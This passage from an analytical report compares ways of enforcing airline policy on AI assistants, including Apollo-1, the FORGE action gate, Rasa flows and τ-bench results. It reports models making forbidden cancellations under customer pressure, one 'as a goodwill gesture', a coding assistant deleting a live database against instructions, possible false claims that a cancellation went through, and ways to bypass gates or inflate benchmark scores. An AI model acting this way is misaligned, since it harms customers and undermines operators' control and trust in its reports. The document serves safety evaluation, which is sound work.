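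The word "not" in the last row means "cannot be shown from the recorded facts". FORGE has only true and false, and it treats anything it cannot derive as false. If the booking time is missing, FORGE can't show that the traveller is within the limit, so it blocks the cancellation. A second rule blocks the cancellation of a trip on which the traveller has already flown a leg, but it does not apply if the record of that leg is missing. FORGE therefore has the same asymmetry as Apollo-1's requirements and prohibitions, but without an explicit value for "unknown". Policy writers have to distinguish unknown from false themselves, for example with the condition `ReservationRetrieved`. Because of that condition, the rule in the table applies only after the assistant has fetched the reservation, so the policy must also require the lookup before any cancellation.

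The reservation number in the last two rows is just as important. SASY describes a customer who holds both a business class reservation and a basic economy one. If a badly written rule required only that the assistant had seen some reservation that may be cancelled, the business class reservation would allow it to cancel the basic economy one. Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy avoids this mistake for eligibility but is looser about consent. It accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation that led to the action, even if the traveller was agreeing to change a different reservation. Their shop policy does tie an earlier confirmation to a specific order, so the looser airline rule is their choice and not a limit of FORGE.

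### The same cancellation at the gate

With FORGE in place, the model starts as it would in the ordinary loop, by fetching the traveller's reservation, which includes the booking time. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the model's instructions also included the airline's policy, so it may well refuse the request correctly by itself, in which case the gate has nothing to block.

Suppose instead that the traveller keeps pleading until the model calls cancel_reservation. FORGE pauses the call. The graph shows that the assistant fetched this reservation, that the ticket is basic economy, and that the booking is 30 hours old. No exception applies, so FORGE derives a denial and the request never reaches the airline's database. The decision is the same whether the traveller says the booking was an accident, says their plans changed, or simply insists.

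FORGE then sends the model an explanation of the denial, often with a suggestion about what to do next. The model might pass the refusal on to the traveller, look for a permitted alternative, or propose the same call and be denied again. It might also tell the traveller that the cancellation has gone through, even though it hasn't. In one set of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, FORGE did not check the assistant's final message, and the attacks that still worked affected this message. Developers can treat messages as actions and check those too, but a rule about the meaning of a sentence is much harder to write than one about a reservation number.

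Some of FORGE's rules use a language model to judge meaning. In a demonstration with a shared personal assistant, one rule stops the assistant from telling a manager why someone is unavailable. A language model checks whether the draft reply gives reasons, such as a medical appointment. Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of check "inherently probabilistic". A rule that depends on the traveller's reason for cancelling may have a similar weakness. FORGE's airline policy takes that reason from the conversation, which is more practical than Apollo-1's ban on customers' claims. But a traveller can lie about being ill, and no gate can detect the lie from the conversation alone.

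### What FORGE guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that two conditions hold. The first, which they call complete mediation, is that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it has any outside effect. The second, faithful observation, is that the facts given to the rules accurately describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities involved.

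The first condition fails if the assistant has another way to reach the reservation system. For example, a tool that opens its own network connection without using the wrapped libraries would bypass the gate. An airline can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only a few tools and no general ability to run code. This is harder with a personal assistant that operates a whole computer.

The second condition depends on small programs that turn the conversation into facts. If one of them records "yes, I'm still here" as consent to a cancellation, the rules will treat the traveller as having agreed. If a tool starts several tasks at once, FORGE may also reach a verdict before registering all of their messages, while its graph is still incomplete.

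The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the policy is right. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE will allow a harmful action if no rule forbids it. In their tests, the airline's written policy allowed only one tool call at a time, but nobody had put that rule into Datalog, and the models broke it in about a third of the airline turns that involved tools, with or without FORGE. Apollo-1 has the same limit, and AUI states that a company must declare a rule before the core can enforce it. Turning a written policy into a complete set of rules is therefore a large part of the work in either design.

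### Hand-drawn flows and cases nobody foresaw

Many companies use an older rule-based method, in which a designer lays out the steps of each task. Rasa, which makes software for building assistants, calls such a sequence a flow. A cancellation flow might ask for the booking reference, fetch the reservation, check how long ago it was made, and then either cancel it or explain why it can't be cancelled. A language model reads the traveller's message and produces commands such as "start this flow" or "set this value". According to Rasa's *Designing the Logic Behind Conversations*, another component, the dialogue manager, then takes the next step within the flow.

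A Rasa flow sets out the information to collect, the systems to use and the branches that matter to the business. Ready-made flows handle corrections, interruptions and changes of mind. When a traveller switches topic, Rasa puts the new flow on top of a stack and returns to the old one afterwards, much as Talk'n'Travel did with its goals. AUI's criticism that an author has to map every path of a drawn flow by hand was true of the telephone systems McTear described, but it is unfair to Rasa's current design. The main difference is that Rasa's designer still fixes the order of the business steps, while Apollo-1 works out the order from the facts each action needs.

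Rasa also lets a designer hand part of a flow to a language model that chooses its own tools. In those steps, the model controls what the assistant does, as in an ordinary agent loop, unless something else checks its choices.

| Design | Who or what chooses the next step | What happens in a case nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | The language model | The model improvises, within whatever the tools accept |
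| Apollo-1 | The core, from the declared facts, actions and policies | The core combines declared actions in a new order if it can, and otherwise refuses |
| FORGE | The language model, subject to a check on each action | The model improvises, and if no rule covers the action, the default decides |
| Rasa flow | The dialogue manager, following the designer's steps | A ready-made flow handles the detour, reports that the assistant can't help, or hands over to a person |

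FORGE's default for actions that no rule mentions can reverse a policy's effect. The published airline rules list what is forbidden and work as intended only if everything else is allowed, so an action that nobody thought about will run. Palumbo and colleagues' policy for classified files instead lists what an assistant may do, and everything else has to stay blocked. An airline that worries more about unauthorised refunds than about unhelpful refusals could write its rules the second way, but it would then have to list every legitimate action in advance, much as it would for Apollo-1.

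A harder case arises when each step is permitted but the combination is odd. The test airline lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin, and it lets business class passengers cancel at any time. After the refusal, the traveller could ask to upgrade to business class and then cancel the upgraded ticket. No rule in Palumbo and colleagues' summary clearly prevents this. With FORGE, the language model might even suggest it. Apollo-1 probably wouldn't suggest it unless the airline had written such an offer into the program, but it could carry out both steps if the traveller asked for them in turn. A pair of Rasa flows could do the same. Someone at the airline would have to notice the combination and write another rule to prevent it.

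## Why might rules justify letting an assistant act on its own?

Apollo-1 and FORGE both keep the language model from having the final say on a cancellation. Writing the rules takes a lot of work, and a company does it in the hope that people can then supervise the assistant less. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some actions are costly or impossible to undo.
2. A language model that usually follows a rule will sometimes break it.
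3. A rule that ordinary software checks outside the model holds every time it applies.
4. Actions that such rules cover therefore need less human supervision.

Some actions are hard to undo, such as giving up a seat that a stranger can buy within the hour. Averages are a poor guide to the risk of such actions, because an assistant that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score for this reason. When an action is easy to reverse, such as picking a seat, a company may reasonably accept a few mistakes, and the case for strict rules is much weaker.

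### Telling a model a rule and enforcing it

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The instruction was only text that the model had read, and nothing in the software prevented the deletion. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The alternative, access control, uses separate software to check whether a program may perform an operation, and would have blocked the deletion whatever the model produced.

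Baracaldo rates policies by how precise they are, and enforcement by how dependable it is. Software can enforce a precise policy, such as a list of forbidden words, with the same result every time, but only a trained model can apply a fuzzy one, such as a ban on hateful speech, and it will make some errors. It is a mistake to rely on a model for a precise rule that software could enforce. The airline's 24-hour limit on cancellations is such a rule, and Baracaldo lists *τ-bench* among the systems that leave rules to the model. That criticism is a little unfair, because *τ-bench* exists to test whether models comply. Baracaldo doesn't object to also putting rules in a model's instructions, since they help it choose a sensible plan.

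Current models still break rules they have been given. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in about 13% to 15% of the episodes that posed a threat, even though the policy was in its instructions. Models are also inconsistent on much simpler tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in sets of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each. The researchers had selected questions that at least one model got wrong, and most of the errors involved images, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would misapply a fare rule.

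Even a rare error matters to a large company. If an airline receives 10,000 cancellation requests a month that its policy forbids, and its model wrongly grants one in 1,000, the airline makes about ten forbidden cancellations a month.

### How small errors add up

AUI argues that errors also compound within a task, since handling a disputed card charge takes ten or fifteen steps. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *N* steps succeed with probability *p*^*N*. At 98% per step, the chance of completing 15 steps without an error is 0.98^15, or about 74%.

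| Reliability per step | Chance of 15 correct steps | Steps at which the chance of no error drops below half |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 74% | 35 |
| 99% | 86% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 693 |

The table also supports a more hopeful reading, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish, even though the gain looks trivial on a short test.

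Real steps are rarely independent, partly because one error can lead to another. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were in later turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks.

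Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic, because mistakes cluster. If the errors in Kelly and colleagues' test had been spread evenly and independently, models with 96% to 98% accuracy would have got all sixteen answers right only 52% to 72% of the time. They did so 85.8% of the time, so their errors must have been concentrated on certain questions. In an extreme case, a model might mishandle every step for 2% of travellers and make no mistakes for the rest. Its success rate would then be 98% both on individual steps and on whole tasks.

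It is also unclear whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a constant risk might explain why success falls on longer tasks, but he later concluded that the risk probably declines. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao shows that comparing success rates on short and long tasks can't settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the curve expected from a declining risk even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the input seem to account for much of the effect. A reliability of 98% on short tasks may therefore not carry over to long ones.

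The formula also treats every error as fatal, but an assistant that picks the wrong date can still correct it before paying. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model. At each step, an assistant that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error. Until it corrects the error, there is a 5% chance at each further step that the error becomes a permanent failure. An assistant that never corrects itself has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, that chance rises to about 60%.

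These numbers are invented, and real assistants may not notice their errors that often. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Since every run had failed, the figures do not show how often agents recover. Better designs can help a great deal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps so that the system could catch errors at each step.

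Mistakes can be corrected until an irreversible action goes through, so a check is most valuable just before one. FORGE puts its gate there, but the gate does little to raise the 74% chance of completing all fifteen steps, because the model still has to take every step and blocking a bad one does not complete the task. A deciding core raises that chance more directly. If software handled ten of the steps without error and the model handled the other five at 98% each, the chance of success would be about 90%. Compounding error is therefore a better argument for Apollo-1's design than for FORGE's, while the danger of forbidden actions supports both.

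### When a rule holds and the result is still wrong

A rule outside the model "holds every time it applies" only in a narrow sense. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that a gate can enforce a policy only if the information it stores is enough to track that policy and the facts it receives are correct. To enforce a limit of one exchange per order, for example, the gate has to store whether the customer has already made one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that none of the calls its gate stopped went through, but this doesn't show whether the facts and rules behind those decisions were right.

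The facts may be wrong because the language model misreads a message or because the company's own records are misleading. Suppose an airline stores booking times in London time and the core reads them as Los Angeles time. A 30-hour-old booking then appears to be 22 hours old, so the core correctly applies the 24-hour rule to the wrong age and cancels a ticket it should not. AUI replies that misreadings lead to failed tasks, not policy violations. That is reasonable when the decisive facts come from accurate company records, but it doesn't address errors in those records, and a traveller whose flight is wrongly cancelled may not care that the assistant obeyed the policy.

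AUI also accepts that Apollo-1 can't enforce a rule nobody has declared, and says the company is responsible for making the rules complete. But it argues that a program is easier to review than written instructions, and that its tests can reveal requests the program doesn't cover. Those tests should be good at finding missing services, but they seem less likely to find a missing prohibition, because a customer who receives a refund against the rules has no reason to complain.

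The model can still read the whole policy and often follows sentences that nobody has turned into code, so it partly covers what a gate misses. Some requirements may always depend on the model or on a person. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), symbolic rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks. Rules can also be wrong, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule with a missing exception will still produce a wrong decision.

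Rules can also fail in cases nobody foresaw. For example, an airline's website might crash during payment, and a traveller might accidentally buy the same basic economy ticket twice. If they notice 30 hours later and ask to cancel one, the rules forbid it, because the airline has not cancelled the flight and the traveller is not ill. A sensible employee would cancel the duplicate anyway. Apollo-1 would refuse unless the company had written an exception or a way to pass the case to a person. FORGE may allow an unforeseen action if no rule forbids it, but the 24-hour rule would block this cancellation too. AUI calls refusal the right kind of failure for a bank's dispute desk but admits that it is a real limit, and it is a bad result for a traveller who has paid twice.

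These problems limit how much supervision rules can replace. A person who approves a cancellation can check both that the policy allows it and that the traveller wants it. Rules can take over the policy check, but they can't establish which flight the traveller had in mind. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. They also cite a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy, in which people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. The need for supervision therefore depends on more than accuracy. Rules can help by picking out the cases a person should see, such as unusually large refunds.

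### Checking the record and changing the rules

A company can also supervise an assistant after it has acted, if the company has a good record of why each action went ahead. AUI uses Apollo-1's record for testing as well as for explaining decisions. A bank can specify, for example, that a certain kind of dispute must go to an analyst and must not result in a credit. Software then checks the record to see whether both requirements were met, without having to interpret what the assistant told the customer. In *NOMOS* (2026), which puts a gate in front of a language model, each rule includes the exact policy sentence it enforces. When the gate blocks a call, the error message includes both the rule and the sentence.

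With an ordinary language-model assistant, an auditor can see every message and tool call but has to infer why the model made them. A gate's record shows why the software allowed or blocked a call, though not why the model proposed it. Neither record can restore a traveller's lost seat, so auditing can replace approval in advance only where the company can reverse a mistake or compensate for it. Auditors also have to look for missing rules, since the gate's record lists only the rules that ran.

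AUI adds that a company can change a rule without retraining anything, but a company that keeps its rules in a model's instructions can do the same by editing the text. Apollo-1 has a clearer advantage in testing the change, because its software can work out which declared rules and actions an edit could affect and which tests to repeat. Nobody can list all the conversations that a new sentence in a model's instructions will affect, so the company has to test a large sample. AUI reports that companies can build a complex assistant in under two days, compared with three to six months for a conventional one, but it does not describe the projects behind these figures.

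Baracaldo recommends an older design from computer security, which keeps the policies in a separate store. One component intercepts each action, and another consults the store and decides whether to allow it. If an airline extends its cancellation limit from 24 to 48 hours, it can change the number in one place without touching the assistant. But a mistyped number in a rule affects every customer the rule applies to until somebody notices, whereas a model's mistakes may affect only a few.

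### Would better models make the rules unnecessary?

If models become reliable enough, writing and maintaining rules may no longer be worthwhile. Raising reliability from 98% to 99.9% per step would make a fifteen-step task fairly safe without any rules. But Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

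A company would also need to know that its model was reliable enough to act on its own. To be 95% confident that the model breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 conversations, it would need about 3,000 test conversations without a single violation. The result would hold only if real customers behaved like the test ones, and the company would have to repeat the tests for each new model. By contrast, it can check a short rule by reading it, although it still has to test the software around the rule.

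Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues for judgement in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It acknowledges that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose, as with the duplicate ticket. Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good values and let it weigh the circumstances, as people trust an experienced professional to do. It also rejects the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

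Askell and colleagues also argue that if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did not serve the person, Claude might learn more broadly to protect itself at other people's expense. This is a reason for caution about training rules into a model, but a gate does not change the model's training. They also think that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgement may not be robust, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. An irreversible refund for a customer who keeps pleading could meet all three conditions.

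Supporters of hybrid systems doubt that better training alone will be enough. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that a neural network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may produce one that violates a constraint. It is also hard to see how the network arrived at a particular output. Belle and Marcus consider neuro-symbolic methods probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and warn that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

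Some of Belle and Marcus's evidence is now out of date. They cite studies from 2025 in which language models struggled with reasoning, but Kelly and colleagues credit the leading models of late 2026 with breakthroughs in mathematics, programming and science. However, some of the mathematical work uses Lean, a language in which a rule-based program checks every step of a proof. Belle and Marcus had already cited this combination of a neural network and a proof checker as a success for their approach.

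Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, takes the opposite view. In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", he argued that systems that use more computing power to search and learn repeatedly outperform those built on human insights. He maintains this view in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with how these networks learn.

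Both were talking about how to build intelligent machines, which is a different problem from enforcing an airline's policy. With enough data, a model may learn more about chess than any expert could write down. But the airline chose the 24-hour limit, and more data will not improve it. Sutton's objection is stronger when rule-writers try to capture judgement, for instance by listing every illness that justifies a refund. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling similarly says in Scientific American that symbolic knowledge can make reasoning more efficient but loses accuracy on subjects with many exceptions, so developers should use it only where it helps.

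## Do rules make acting assistants more reliable in tests?

Most of the evidence comes from one fictional airline, which Yao and colleagues built for *τ-bench*. AUI, the FORGE team and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have all tested rules on it or its successor. The airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 American cities.

### A simulated customer and a database check

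Each of the 50 airline tasks begins with instructions that the assistant can't see. In one, a second language model plays Mia Li, who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, or to cancel and rebook if the airline won't allow the change. The assistant reads the policy, talks to her, and finds that she bought a basic economy ticket 21 hours ago. It should refuse to change the flight, but it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one because she is still within the 24-hour limit.

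When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the assistant's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a total price. The assistant must pass both checks to get any credit. Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database, which makes grading easy and consistent. But because the program checks only the outcome, an assistant can pass even if it breaks the policy by booking the right flight without first getting the customer's approval.

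In the 2024 results, even the best model, GPT-4o, passed only 35.2% of the airline tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed 34.7%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 10.8%. In a separate comparison, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the models' instructions. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Evidently, GPT-4o had been using the policy, though not very well, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had hardly been using it.

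τ²-bench, which appeared in 2025, keeps the airline and the shop and adds a telecoms company. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, the telecoms customer has tools too, so the assistant has to talk the customer through some steps that it can't take itself. The best model now passes more than 98% of the telecoms tasks, and Palumbo and colleagues skipped them for that reason. The airline tasks have proved harder.

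### Four attempts at the same task

Passing a task once doesn't show that an assistant will pass it again. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, runs the airline test continuously and publishes the results in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). In one task, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. GPT-4o mini refused in one run, but in another it looked up the reservation, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund.

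Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k for this problem. It is the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an assistant attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k successful attempts. Suppose an assistant attempts one task four times and succeeds three times.

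| k | Ways to pick k of the 4 attempts | Ways in which all k succeeded | Estimate for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This assistant would score 100% on it with two attempts. The measure makes sense for code because a programmer can run all the versions and keep the one that works, but an airline can't make several attempts at cancelling a customer's trip and then choose the best.

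GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task eight times in a row, was below 25%. That is still far above the roughly 2% expected if every attempt had the same independent 61% chance of success, so some tasks must be reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard.

### Faulty tasks and credit for doing nothing

The airline test has serious faults. Researchers at Princeton University report in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems. Some answer keys contradict the policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids the assistant to cancel. Other tasks are ambiguous or involve dates that have already passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separately found errors in 25 tasks: nine with inconsistent policies, eight with ambiguous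 instructions, and eight with mistakes in the database or the grading.

These faults greatly affect the scores. The best result is 58.8% in Princeton's table for all 50 tasks, but 83.1% on the 26 tasks without known faults, which Princeton lists separately in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

An assistant can also pass many tasks by doing nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a program that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks, which is more than GPT-4o scored in 2024. The correct outcome of these tasks is often a refusal, so leaving the database unchanged counts as success. On the shop tasks, the same program scores only 6%.

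Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, count 24 tasks in their version of the airline test in which the assistant should change nothing. In those tasks, a gate that blocks a forbidden cancellation will often turn a failure into a pass, even if the assistant then explains the refusal badly. Gates therefore raise scores more on the airline test than they would on a test made up mostly of legitimate bookings.

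### Apollo-1's scores

The most striking results for a rule-based core come from the company that sells it. AUI published these figures for Apollo-1 in 2025:

| Test | Apollo-1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* airline tasks | 90.8% to 92.5% | Claude 4 Sonnet, 60% |
| 111 live booking chats on Google Flights | 83% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 22% |
| 120 live shopping chats on Amazon | 90.8% | Amazon's assistant Rufus, 16.7% |

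AUI itself ran the tests on Apollo-1. It called the airline result preliminary and promised a full report, with pass^1 to pass^4, for December 2025. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* lists 26 runs by its own team on the same test, but it has no entry for Apollo-1 that could serve as an outside check. The figures are for the 2025 version of Apollo-1, and AUI has since changed how the product works.

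Apollo-1's airline score of 90.8% is hard to reconcile with the faults in the test. It amounts to passing about 45 of the 50 tasks. Only 26 tasks have no known fault, so Apollo-1 would have had to pass at least 19 of the 24 faulty ones. This is possible, because a sensible assistant may still happen to match the answer key of an ambiguous task, but an assistant that follows the policy strictly ought to fail when the answer key violates that policy. AUI may have used corrected tasks, but then the comparison would be unfair to the other models if their scores came from the original tasks. Those scores may well have come from the original tasks, since AUI gives OpenAI's o3 54.2% and Princeton measured 54% on them.

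It is also unclear how much of the 30-point lead comes from rules, because the ordinary software around a model can matter just as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that in Princeton's runs, o3 passed 54% of the tasks with software made for this test, but only 20% with a general-purpose program that the team also used for other tests. With that program, Claude Opus 4 scored 44%, compared with the 59.6% that AUI gives for it.

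Anyone who prepares an assistant for a public test can read the tasks first. Princeton withdrew one set of results in December 2025 after finding that the assistant's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Nothing suggests that AUI did this, but someone writing rules for 50 known tasks has many opportunities to fit the rules to those tasks, even without meaning to.

The live chats avoid this problem, but a conversation on Google Flights has no answer key. Somebody has to judge whether it succeeded, and AUI has a commercial interest in that judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a small, fast model, not Google's best at the time.

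AUI did publish one airline conversation that shows the behaviour it is selling. A customer wants to book a friend onto a flight for 375 dollars and pay with a 500-dollar certificate. Apollo-1 warns that the remaining 125 dollars will be lost, the kind of warning that the customer with the keyboard and the thermostat needed. Apollo-1 makes the booking only after the customer switches to a gift card and a credit card and declines insurance and bags.

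### FORGE with three models

Palumbo and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They ran every airline task four times with each of three models, both with and without their gate, FORGE. The models had the written policy in both conditions, so the difference comes from enforcing the rules rather than knowing them. Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer in every run.

| Model | pass^1 without and with FORGE | pass^4 without and with FORGE | Seconds per attempt | Cost per attempt |
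|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64% → 72% | 59.8 → 62.1 | $0.489 → $0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34% → 62% | 78.4 → 82.0 | $0.112 → $0.114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76% → 68% | 63.0 → 68.0 | $0.170 → $0.178 |

FORGE added two to five seconds to an attempt and at most two cents to its cost, which includes the cost of running the simulated customer. The check itself is almost instant, so much of the added time probably comes from extra exchanges after a blocked call. A traveller would hardly notice the delay in a conversation that already lasts about a minute.

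The pass^4 column shows that failures cluster on certain tasks. Without FORGE, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 78.5% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect it to pass all four attempts on about 38% of tasks (0.785^4). It did so on 32 of the 50 tasks, or 64%. All 43 of its failed attempts therefore fell on the other 18 tasks, where it succeeded in 29 of 72 attempts.

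For an airline, failures concentrated in a few tasks are better than the same number scattered at random. If staff can work out which kinds of request cause the failures, they can handle those themselves and leave the rest to the assistant. But a score on this test then depends heavily on a few difficult tasks, some of which may be faulty.

FORGE's benefit was just as concentrated. Palumbo and colleagues looked at 150 combinations of a model and an airline task. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of them, and on those the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while pass^4 rose from 6.1% to 51.5%. In the other 117, the success rate was 84.8% with and without FORGE. This is good evidence that the gate caused the improvement.

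FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline attempts. Of these calls, 42 were cancellations that the policy didn't allow, and 22 would have added bags that nobody had requested. The assistant still passed 52 of the 68 attempts, perhaps because FORGE explains each block to the model.

Gemini's small decline looks like chance. FORGE blocked something in only two of Gemini's 50 tasks, and Gemini did better on those two with FORGE than without it. The decline came from the other 48 tasks. About 8 of the 28 points that GPT-5.2 gained in pass^4 also came from tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing, so FORGE's blocking can't explain them. But most of the gains in pass^1 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came from tasks in which FORGE did block something.

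The gain was smaller on the shop tasks, where the average success rate rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. FORGE blocked calls in about one attempt in ten, much as it did on the airline tasks, but the models already had a 74% success rate on the affected tasks without the gate.

### Which failures rules can catch

A gate can only help with failures that involve a forbidden action, and many don't. Yao and colleagues examined 36 shop conversations in which GPT-4o had failed. They attributed a quarter of the failures to wrong decisions, such as misapplying a rule. In more than half, the model had put a wrong detail in a tool call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In the rest, it had handled only part of the request.

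In one of OpenRouter's airline examples, a customer asks to downgrade five business-class reservations and wants to know the total saving. GPT-4o mini makes all five changes correctly but fails the task because it reports a saving of 14,965 dollars instead of 23,553. A gate would miss this error because every action the model took was allowed.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers measured forbidden actions directly in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. On a corrected set of 50 airline tasks, they first used their rules only to record violations, without blocking anything. GPT-4o broke at least one rule in 52% of the tasks. GPT-5 did so in 20%, and the researchers couldn't tell in another 10%. These figures may overstate the harm a little, because the researchers counted a call as unsafe if the model couldn't supply a detail that a rule needed, such as the customer's ID.

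When the rules could block calls, the violations disappeared. The success rate rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5. Each task was attempted once, so GPT-4o completed six more tasks and GPT-5 one more, and neither difference is statistically significant. In a different test, where GPT-5 acted as a voice assistant in a car, its success rate on 100 tasks rose from 59% to 72%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Rules may therefore still help a model with one policy even if they add little with another.

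LEANGUARD, a gate whose rules are written in the proof language Lean, prevented violations but did not make models more successful. *LEANGUARD* reports tests of five Qwen models on the airline, shop and telecoms tasks. The models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it. Their average success rate was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when it only refused a call, and 70.9% when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% is not statistically significant.

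"No violations" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same rules both block the calls and count the violations. The LEANGUARD team therefore used a language model to check for breaches of the full written policy, including the parts that nobody had turned into rules. It found breaches in 9.7% of conversations without the gate and in 6.5% with the gate and its explanations. The language model makes mistakes, but these figures probably show more realistically how much a gate improves compliance with the full policy.

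### Showing, warning or blocking

A rule can be useful without blocking anything. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using the same 16 airline rules with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. In one version, the software added a note to the records the model looked up, listing the relevant facts and the rules that applied. In another, it stopped a forbidden call once and explained why, but allowed the call if the model repeated it. In the strictest version, it blocked every forbidden call. The model made 100 attempts under each condition and always had the written policy.

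| What the software did | Attempts passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39% | 26 |
| Showed the facts and the rules that applied | 52% | 4 |
| Warned once, then allowed the call | 49% | 8 |
| Blocked the call | 54% | 0 |

Blocking raised the success rate by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 26. The three versions with rules had success rates too close to rank, and most of the gain seems to come from giving the model the right facts at the right moment. Blocking had a clearer effect on forbidden changes. After a warning, the model sometimes gave in to a persistent customer. In one case, the customer said a colleague had already promised the cancellation, and the model answered that it would go ahead "as a goodwill gesture".

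The same gate made almost no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model from a later generation. Its success rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could easily be chance, and its pass^4 fell from 56% to 52%. Without the gate, it had tried a forbidden action in only 3.5% of attempts, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its wrong changes were allowed actions with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight, card or passenger. An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, broke the rules in 3% of attempts, so size alone doesn't predict how much a model needs a gate.

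Zhang and colleagues adjusted two of their rules after comparing them with the test's official solutions. In one case, they removed a ban on cancelling a trip that the customer had already begun, because some of the official solutions cancelled such trips. This made the rules fit the test better, though not necessarily the airline's policy.

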